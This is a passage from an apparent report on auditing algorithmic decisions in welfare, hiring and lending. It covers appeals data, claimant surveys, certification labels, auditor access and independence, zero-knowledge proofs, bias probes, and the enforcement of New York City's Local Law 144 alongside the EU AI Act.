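Appeals can also mislead an auditor about which group fares worse. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 500 people in each of two groups, and 10% of those in the first group appeal but only 2% in the second. If every appeal succeeds, the first group will win 50 and the second 10. An agency that corrects only the problems people report will mostly help those who are most able to complain.

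Published figures are often too vague to help. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) quotes an Australian agency's annual report for 2019–20. That report came out before a royal commission examined Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly demanded repayments from people on benefits. The agency recorded 276,589 feedback contacts, 32.1% of which expressed dissatisfaction with a decision, outcome or payment. That category combined rejected claims with long waits, so the percentage doesn't show how many decisions were wrong.

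They also cite a British report that one government service checked 146,000 claims and that 87,000 of those checks led to a changed award. That is 60%, but if the service chose claims that already looked doubtful, the figure is weak evidence about the rest.

Appeal records are more useful if they state which fact or rule was wrong, which version of the system was in use, what the reviewer changed and how long it took. Staff can then look for the same fault in other cases. If one person wins an appeal because the system counted a month's wages twice, the agency should search for every other file with duplicate wages and correct them without waiting for more appeals.

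The appeal process also needs checking, because an appeal reviewer can defer to the software as easily as the original reviewer can. The agency could give some appeals to a second reviewer who can't see the score or the first decision, and compare the results.

### What benefit claimants think of automated decisions

People judged by an automated system may want different things from it than the general public does. Dong and colleagues surveyed 3,249 people in the US and UK about using AI to decide benefit claims. In the first two surveys, participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that was usually faster but wrongly rejected more claims, on a scale from 0 ("definitely a public servant") to 100 ("definitely the AI program"). Some gave their own view, while others predicted how the opposite group, claimants or non-claimants, would answer.

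| | US survey | UK survey |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
| Normal wait for a decision | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Extra wrongful rejections accepted for each week saved | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much less willing claimants were to let AI decide | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Non-claimants' overestimate of claimants' willingness | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
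| Claimants' underestimate of non-claimants' willingness | 4.8 points | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The gap between the groups was modest on a 100-point scale but appeared in both countries. Non-claimants in the UK overestimated claimants' willingness even though the researchers paid them for accurate predictions. Knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits made no clear difference. Officials who have never depended on the benefit therefore shouldn't assume they can speak for claimants, even if they are very sympathetic.

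In the third survey, 800 people in the US chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants cared about accuracy to a similar degree, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. This result is awkward for agencies, which often promote automation as a way to spare claimants a long wait.

The researchers told some UK participants that they could ask for redress if the AI program unfairly rejected their claim. These participants believed they could appeal, but their preferences hardly changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. The Max Planck Society's press release about the study, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), reports that the information slightly increased trust, which is more favourable than the published result. The experiment tested only a description of an appeal procedure, so claimants who have seen appeals succeed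 quickly might respond differently.

In the surveys, the less people wanted the AI program to decide, the more they expected to lose trust in a government that used it. They answered both questions about the same scenarios, which may exaggerate the connection. The expected loss of trust was more closely related to extra wrongful rejections than to speed. The first two surveys date from 2022, according to *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

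### Do audit labels increase trust?

Few people will read an audit report, so some organisations have proposed putting a certification label on systems that pass. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested a Swiss label with 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". In the study, 302 people in Switzerland rated their trust in AI systems in imaginary situations, before and after learning that the systems had the label. Average trust on a 100-point scale rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses, such as hiring, and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes ones, such as recommending music.

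All participants saw the label, so there was no control group. Some may have raised their second rating because they guessed what the researchers were looking for. In separate interviews, only two of 12 people understood "fair user interaction" as the label defined it, a serious problem for a label meant to communicate fairness. Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures could encourage "blind trust".

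Later studies disagree about whether labels work. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not raise trust, except among people who trusted the issuing institution. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, describe a theory that labels have the most effect when people already find a system moderately trustworthy, which could explain the mixed results.

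de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, reported more positive results from three experiments. Labels increased both trust and people's intention to use a system, especially if they listed the principles that the system met. The first experiment compared people who saw a label with others who didn't, which avoids the main weakness of the Swiss survey, but its 128 participants were mostly young adults recruited through social media. The researchers also found that seeing a labelled system reduced trust in unlabelled ones. A good system whose maker can't afford certification could therefore lose users for no good reason.

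### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude to a system, while trustworthiness depends on how well the system works. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) warns that people who overestimate a system may become less vigilant, and those who underestimate it may ignore correct results. A label should therefore raise trust in good systems without raising it in bad ones. The survey by Scharowski and colleagues described hypothetical systems, so it can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

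How much trust a label deserves depends on how often faulty systems get one. Suppose half of all hiring tools are sound, and a certifier passes 95% of the sound ones. If it also passes 60% of the faulty ones, the chance that a labelled tool is sound is:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.61

If it passes only 10% of the faulty ones, the chance is 0.90. Job applicants can't tell a strict certifier from a lax one by the label, so they might trust both equally.

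OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's second-hand summary of an experiment with 644 people, reports that certification raised trust and lowered vigilance before participants used a system for identifying bacterial infestation. Once they had used it, its reliability mattered much more, and poor performance disappointed them more if the system was certified. But people can adjust their trust this way only if they see the system's mistakes. A rejected job applicant usually sees one decision and cannot tell whether it was wrong.

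A reassuring label on an unreliable system is therefore a failure of the audit, even if surveys show that trust has risen. The label may discourage people from appealing, which would remove one of the few ways to discover the system's errors. This risk grows as the label ages. The Swiss label lasts three years and includes two audits in that time, whereas providers withdrew several of the language models in Facchini's study within about 18 months of the first test. A label should state which version and which use the auditor tested, give the error rates for each group, and expire when the system changes substantially.

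Benefit claimants can't take their claim to another agency with a better label, so the agency should publish how many unchallenged refusals its random checks found to be wrong, how many appeals succeeded, how long appeals took, and whether it has repaid the people it wrongly refused.

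## Auditor independence and access

People can judge an audit better if they know what the auditor could examine and who chose and paid the auditor. In Barcelona, for example, the audit team could not judge the software itself because its matching logic was secret.

### What each kind of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal calculations, and retrain the model as a test. Outside-the-box access covers information about the system's development and use, such as code, training data and the developer's own test results.

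| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Whether a changed name or other input changes the decision, and the gap between groups on the cases tested | How the system treats other cases, what causes a gap, and whether real applicants get the same answers |
| Model internals | What information the model carries, and whether altering it changes decisions | Whether the target was a good choice, and whether staff follow the model |
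| Documents, staff and decision records | Why developers chose the target, what they knew about its faults, and who received which decision | How the model would treat people unlike past applicants |

Querying a model can reveal a fault but can rarely rule one out, because nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may adjust its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect conversations and look for signs of this, while one with access to its internals can check whether its activations contain information about the user's politics. If they don't, that is much stronger evidence that the chatbot won't adjust its answers this way. If they do, the chatbot may still not be adjusting its answers, since a model can carry information without using it. In hiring, an auditor will rarely find that a model's activations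 contain no information about an applicant's sex, because models can usually infer it from a résumé even without a name.

Auditors can learn things from a system's documents that they can't learn from the model. For example, a specification stating that the US health care algorithm predicted cost, not illness, would have pointed an auditor to the problem straight away.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, because it gives concrete evidence about the system, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that queries are not enough, but their case for opening up the model rests largely on rare failures and hidden capabilities in general-purpose AI. Disparities in lending are usually common enough to show in the lender's decisions, so an auditor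 should probably ask for decision records and documents before the model's weights.

Many auditors lack both independence and access. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people in and around the field, of whom 56 had worked on an audit. No internal auditor reported lacking access to necessary data or technical components, but 58% of hired contractors and half of the independent outsiders did. These groups had at most 16 people each, so the percentages are rough.

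### Companies' reasons for limiting access

Companies worry about trade secrets, customers' privacy and cost when they give auditors access. Even letting auditors query a model can put trade secrets at risk, because someone who collects enough of its answers can train a copy of it.

Secure access can address much of the concern that auditors might leak a company's confidential information. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors run their analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy the model. Auditors could also develop tests on a mock model with mock data, then have the company run those tests on the real model and data. For the deepest access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues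 argue that a company's own employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

Such an interface is still difficult to design. Some intermediate results could let an auditor reconstruct the model, so a company needs a way to object to a particular request, and a neutral party has to settle any dispute. But secrecy is a weak argument for refusing all access. *Outsider Oversight* compared 13 audit schemes in fields such as finance, medicine and food, and all of them gave auditors some access to confidential information.

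The same secure room helps protect privacy, because auditors can study coded decision records there without taking them away. It doesn't reduce the cost of an audit, and probably adds to it. *Outsider Oversight* cites an estimate that publicly traded US companies spent an average of $2.2 million each on the financial reporting requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A small company can't afford to spend a similar amount on auditing a low-stakes tool, which is a good reason to match the depth of an audit to the harm a system could do.

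Some companies resist audits for a less respectable reason. Several people interviewed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues said that company lawyers prefer not to know about discrimination, because knowing might create liability. An internal audit lead summarised the attitude as "we're going to find a problem, then we're gonna have to fix it". Offering such a company a secure interface won't change its mind, so the law has to require the audit.

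### When the company chooses and pays the auditor

HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. The audit covered the documentation for one of HireVue's assessments, along with interviews, but did not independently test its data or models. HireVue set the scope, handled the publicity and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the report. Critics accused the company of misrepresenting the findings.

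Its competitor pymetrics was more open. Outside researchers examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data and published their methods and results. But pymetrics paid for the work and helped to choose the questions, and several of its employees were co-authors. Other researchers objected in an open letter when the company marketed the study as a "third-party audit".

Neither case proves that payment changed a finding. Better evidence comes from other industries, much of it collected in *Outsider Oversight*. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the company they audited. Car owners tend to abandon emissions testers who fail their vehicles, and testers who also sell other services pass more cars that should fail. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient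 with factories they had visited before. Auditors of AI systems have at least as much room for leniency, because there is often no agreed measurement, like an emissions reading, to check a favourable report against.

An auditor can criticise the company that pays it. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official, and Megan Cacace of Relman Colfax, the firm that later monitored Upstart. In their 2020 report, they called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook was not obliged to make the changes they called for, and it replied that it would not make all of them.

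### Audits that provide cover

"Audit-washing" is critics' term for an audit that creates an appearance of accountability without the substance. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* gives an example from privacy regulation. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that have violated people's privacy to obtain outside assessments. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it in several cases during the same period, including some that suggested it had broken wiretapping laws. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals, so a company with undemanding goals can do well.

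Casper and colleagues similarly argue that weak AI audits can give regulators false confidence and so prevent proper scrutiny. The examples show that this can happen, but not how often. A limited audit is still useful if readers know its limits. A report that says "we tested 2,000 invented applications and did not see any real decisions" would not mislead readers, but a badge based on the same work might. Every audit report should therefore state what access the auditor had and what the company refused.

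Even a rigorous audit can fail if nobody acts on it. In Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the organisation did not make, and 28 of 43 said the organisation had not committed to fixing problems within a set time.

### Accreditation

Accreditation means a recognised body checks an auditor's competence and can withdraw its approval. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. A firm that meets the standard may be well qualified to examine procedures but have little experience measuring outcomes.

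*Outsider Oversight* compares audit schemes, and in every one where the company chooses and pays a third-party auditor, the auditor needs accreditation. The evidence for training and common standards is fairly good. Food safety inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. The evidence on licensing by the state is mixed, and very detailed rules can encourage auditors to tick boxes.

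Respondents to Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey ranked accreditation among the three least important of 13 possible regulations, well behind a legal duty to have audits. That order seems right, because accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors but doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to please the client.

### Auditors assigned by a regulator

A regulator could deal with that conflict by collecting a fee from companies, choosing an auditor for each one and paying the auditors from the pooled fees. This remedy has the strongest evidence, although the randomised trial behind it concerned pollution, not software. Regulators lack the staff to do all the audits themselves, but they could assign accredited private firms.

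*Outsider Oversight* also recommends an oversight board that could discipline auditors, stop them from selling other services to the same clients and decide whether to rotate them. Rotation is the least certain of these measures to help, because a new auditor has no friendships to protect but may need months to understand a complicated system. If no regulator is willing to choose the auditor, a company can choose one jointly with its critics, as Upstart did when it appointed its monitor with two advocacy groups.

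### Protection and data for outside researchers

Auditors who have no contract with a company can choose their own questions and publish what they find, but the company can obstruct them. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its adverts, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. One US federal court held that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the main anti-hacking law, but a journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that such work still carried a risk of prosecution because courts were divided.

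Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic audit studies and examples from journalism, law, government, consulting and civil society. They found that only some audits led to accountability, and that journalists' work had the most impact. Reporters' investigations helped to end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants. The law firm Foxglove helped to reverse the use of an algorithm that graded British school-leavers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to academics, because it sets a broad sample of academic papers against prominent organisations from other fields. Even so, it shows that giving only universities access to data, as some laws and proposals do, would exclude some of the most effective auditors.

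Legal protection for researchers should depend on their conduct rather than their occupation. A researcher who follows security rules and doesn't sell what they learn could receive immunity and access to data, and lose both for breaking the rules. The data also has to be usable. Social scientists who had an agreement with Facebook received incomplete data late and without a clear explanation of what the variables meant.

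### Publishing the results

Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven linked to documentation and four to results. Yet 82% of respondents favoured mandatory disclosure. They were split almost evenly between publishing everything and publishing only the main measures.

*Outsider Oversight* proposes a register of all audit reports, with summaries available either to everyone or to people whose requests are approved, and notes that regulators may already be entitled to see more. The register would stop a company from hiding a bad report or misquoting a good one. Publication can also distort audits. When some US cities published restaurant hygiene grades, the grades became inflated. That risk is greater if an audited business chooses its own auditor, so publication works best when auditors are assigned. The register should include recommendations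 that the company rejected, with its reasons.

### Checking that test answers match real decisions

A company may behave differently when it knows that someone is testing its system, so an auditor needs evidence that the answers in the test match the decisions real people receive.

The simplest check uses past decisions. The auditor draws cases at random from the complete log, submits the same files to the test system and compares the answers. If the two would disagree on 2% of files, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement:

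1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

A disagreement may have an innocent cause, such as a software update or random variation in a language model's answers, so the auditor should check the software version and run the file again. The log could also be incomplete or wrong. To test it, the auditor can ask some applicants for their decision letters and look for those decisions in the log.

Unannounced tests help because organisations can behave differently when they expect an inspection. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which patients at 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards during inspection periods. An auditor of a hiring tool can submit matched applications through the ordinary website without telling the company when. Announced visits are still useful for interviewing staff and reading documents, since people need time to prepare for those.

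### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography can show that a company is using the audited model. The company first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model without revealing it. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced a given decision. The proof reveals nothing beyond that fact. If the company had switched models, it could not produce a valid proof.

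*FairProof* (2024) describes a system that lets a bank's customer verify this, as well as a certificate of how fairly the model treats cases like theirs. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) extends the idea to a company's recorded decisions. The auditor can check that the decisions came from the certified model and that the gap between groups stayed below a public limit, without seeing the model or the clients' data.

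Proofs of fairness have been slow to produce. *FairZK* (2025) reports one for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. That is practical for many credit models, but large language models have billions of parameters. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) warns that these certificates rest on assumptions that can fail. A proof also covers only the calculation, not the choice of target or how staff use the result.

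### Bias probes

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose a way to measure a disparity with few queries while revealing less about the model. The auditor submits one person from each group together and receives only the difference between their decisions. With two groups, the answer is:

f = h(x₁) − h(x₂)

Here h is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, so f is 1, 0 or −1. The average of f over many pairs equals the gap in approval rates, however the auditor pairs people up. If a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the average is 0.2. The auditor can also average f among pairs with particular incomes, to see where the gap is widest.

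To save queries, the auditor starts with a set of candidate rules for how the model might treat pairs. The procedure then goes through randomly drawn pairs:

1. If all the remaining candidates predict the same answer for a pair, skip it.
2. Otherwise, ask the company for the answer.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted a different answer.

After enough pairs, there is a high probability that any surviving rule is wrong on at most a small share ε of new pairs. A wrong prediction of f is off by at most 2, so the error in the average gap is at most 2ε. If ε is 1%, the estimate is within two percentage points, apart from sampling error in the pool of people used to calculate it. Ordinary random sampling could take about 4,800 queries per group to reach that precision. The new method may need far fewer if the candidate rules are simple, but the published bounds leave out constant factors,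 so an auditor can't use them to calculate the exact number of queries. The guarantee also assumes that the true rule is among the candidates, which is hard to ensure for a large neural network.

Ajarra and Basu prove that choosing a limited set of such queries that identifies the model is NP-complete, meaning no efficient method is known for solving every case. This doesn't make every model safe from copying, because an answer of 1 reveals both decisions, an approval and a refusal. Only an answer of 0 hides them.

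They also consider a company that falsifies some of its answers. The auditor replaces each question with many questions about similar pairs and takes the most common answer. Let p be the highest chance that the company falsifies any one answer, and ρ the highest chance that a similar pair would honestly get a different answer. The chance that a single answer misleads the auditor is then at most:

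β = p + ρ − pρ

If the original method needs N questions and the auditor accepts a probability δ of failure, the number of repeats for each question is:

R = 2 / (1 − 2β)² × ln(2N / δ), rounded up

Suppose the auditor has 200 questions (N = 200), and δ and ρ are both 0.05. If the company falsifies up to 10% of answers, the auditor must ask each question 36 times, making 7,200 queries in all. If it falsifies up to 30%, the auditor must ask each question 166 times, making 33,200 queries. Once the share of falsified answers (β) reaches one half, the guarantee fails however many queries the auditor makes. A company that answers every test query with a different model from the one it uses for real decisions far exceeds that limit, so the auditor would still have to compare the answers with real decisions.

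## Legal duties and how mandatory audits have worked

Many remedies for weak audits assume that a law compels companies to have one. New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test of that assumption, because it was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city council passed it in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023.

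The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". Before using one to fill jobs based in the city, an employer must make sure that an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

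### What the auditor calculates

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the auditor's calculations. If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and then calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median. The group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

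The department illustrates this with an imaginary tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". These are some of its figures:

| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

The comparison between women and men passes the four-fifths rule, but Asian women scored above the median only a third as often as Hispanic men. Chance may explain much of that gap, because the groups are tiny and the auditor compares 14 of them. The rule doesn't require the auditor to test whether the gap is due to chance.

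Local Law 144 imposes no consequences for a bad audit result. According to DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer need not take any specific action after an audit, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Scoring rates can also be equal for two groups even when the employer interviews them at different rates. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest-scoring applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33.

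An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. A percentage is a poor guide to whether a group is too small to analyse. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, which is more than enough for a reliable comparison. The culture-fit example, by contrast, includes groups of four. The summary must still give the size and rate of any excluded group, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

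The required audit doesn't cover age or disability. It also can't use estimates of race or sex, such as those based on surnames, so the auditor depends on what applicants choose to disclose.

The law doesn't create a right to opt out of the tool, although some summaries, including DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), mention one. The notice only has to explain how to request an alternative process if one is available, and the employer doesn't have to provide one.

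### How employers decide that the law does not cover them

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Whether a tool is covered therefore depends on how the employer describes its own procedure.

Suppose two retailers buy the same résumé scorer. The first gives the score half the weight and splits the rest between a recruiter's rating and years of experience. It needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other factors. The second gives the score and the recruiter's rating half the weight each, so it doesn't need one. But Wilson and colleagues found that people tend to follow such recommendations. If the second retailer's recruiters see the score before they give their rating, the tool may have more influence there than at the first retailer.

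The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific job, so an employer can use unaudited software to search a résumé bank and decide whom to invite. It excludes scoring formulas whose inputs and weights people choose by hand, even if those weights are deliberately discriminatory. It places duties only on employers and employment agencies, not on the vendor that built the tool, even though the vendor usually holds the data an auditor needs.

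Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024). They conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. They also found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Some of the researchers had taken part in the public consultation on the rules alongside civil society groups, so they weren't neutral about the definition. But the wording of the final rule supports their account of how much it leaves employers to decide.

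### How few employers posted an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used a tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Some may have emailed their notices, which is allowed, or posted their audits where the students couldn't find them. Others may have commissioned an audit and illegally withheld the results. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

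Employers have good reason to stay in that position. At $1,500 a day, one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks there is a 1% chance of paying that, the expected cost is $5,475. But publishing a poor impact ratio could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more.

The law may also have changed employers' behaviour in a way that audit counts don't show. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using AI hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement. It is unknown whether applicants are better off, because nobody has to audit the recruiters who replaced the software.

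### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. The law doesn't always cover such software, so the difference between these percentages doesn't show how many companies broke the law.

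At least one impact ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.80. That earlier study had 386 ratios from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, so even if only 4% fall below 0.80, the average report contains about one. In Gerchick and colleagues' data, every ratio below 0.80 came from a comparison by race or by race and sex together, so a company that advertised only its results by sex would have shown none of them.

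Missing data is a more serious problem than the ratios themselves. In 83% of audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants are of unknown race, the group's selection rate lies between:

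s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

The limits are the values that would result if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and were either all rejected (lower limit) or all selected (upper limit).

In one of the department's worked examples, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, the group with the highest rate, so the impact ratio is 0.84. Another 250 applicants were of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anything from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many the tool selected. It is very unlikely that they all were. But even if Black people made up the same share of the unknown applicants as of the known ones, or 38 people, the ratio would fall to 0.77 if the tool rejected all of them.

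In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the proportional one. Many of the published ratios are therefore not enough to claim that a tool passed. Both percentages are worst cases, so they don't show that the tools discriminate.

Some ratios came from data that could not show how the tool treats people. About 16% of reports used "test data", which the rule allows when an employer has too few real decisions. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

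Most of the other reports used real decisions, but employers may pool theirs with those of other users of the same tool. An employer that contributes only a little data, or has never used the tool before, can then post the combined result as its own. Audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained some identical figures, which Gerchick and colleagues think probably came from the same analyses. Pooling makes it easier to reach a reliable sample, but it can hide one employer's disparity among the others' decisions. Suppose five employers each contribute 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Four select 30% of both groups, and the fifth selects 30% of one and 15% of the other. The pooled impact ratio is 0.90, while the fifth employer's is 0.50.

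Many reports also failed to follow the rules. The law requires audits to state when the employer began using the tool, but 86% omitted this date. More than half contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

Some companies nevertheless made large claims, including one vendor that said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

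Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination. They published their data and code, so anyone who suspects them of bias can check the calculations.

### The State Comptroller's findings

In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, the head of DCWP, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said the department took an "education-first" approach and had not received many complaints.

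The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published a critical report in December 2025. The department received two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news story from Hoodline.

The way the city's 311 helpline handled complaints explains the low number. When the Comptroller's staff telephoned the helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, DLA Piper reports. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

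The Comptroller then repeated the department's check of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, where the department had found one problem. They concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has tested these potential violations in a hearing. But all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the check covered some of the more cooperative employers and left out those that had published nothing.

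Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. The low level of enforcement is therefore partly the department's choice.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more technical help from the city's technology office. But it declined to look into why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations. Those refusals are hard to defend, because the department can't know how common violations are if it relies on complaints and doesn't look into why it receives so few.

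Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says that Sam Levine, who took over as commissioner early in 2026, has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their hiring tools. But most of the recent work it describes concerns prices, fees and subscriptions. WilmerHale and DLA Piper advise companies on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt's employer, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits under this law, so all three firms stand to gain from predictions of a crackdown.

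The council is also considering a bill to create an AI oversight office inside the department, with its own complaints portal. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) already requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes several uses of AI as high-risk, including recruiting workers, judging creditworthiness and deciding on welfare benefits. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

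Most of the duties fall on the system's provider, not on the deployer, which is the employer or agency that uses it. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine its data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Public bodies, and companies that assess people's creditworthiness, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using a system, but ordinary private employers do not have to.

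The provider of a system for hiring, credit or welfare normally checks its own compliance, without an outside auditor. If it follows the European standards on quality management, and those on bias once they are finished, it will be presumed to comply. The EU is less strict here than New York, which requires an auditor from outside the company, but it is stricter in most other respects. A regulator can demand the documentation, require changes or withdraw the system from the market. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

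The Act also has a scope problem, since a provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list is not really high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons, and it cannot use the exemption if the system profiles people, which most tools for ranking applicants do. This test is tighter than New York's because it depends mainly on what the system does, not on how much weight a manager says it has, but nobody can yet say how well it works.

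### State laws that replace audits with notices

No other jurisdiction in this table has copied New York's independent bias audit:

| Law | Starts | Main duties | Bias testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Publish audit results and notify applicants | Independent audit every year |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | Notify employees, and avoid AI with discriminatory effects | Not required |
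| Colorado, 2026 act | 1 January 2027 | Notice, explanation and review | Not required |
| California, privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | Notice, access to information and a qualified right to opt out | No independent audit |
| Connecticut, SB5 | 1 October 2027 | Notify applicants and employees | Not required |
| EU, AI Act | 2 December 2027 | Risk management, documentation and human oversight | Provider tests its own system |

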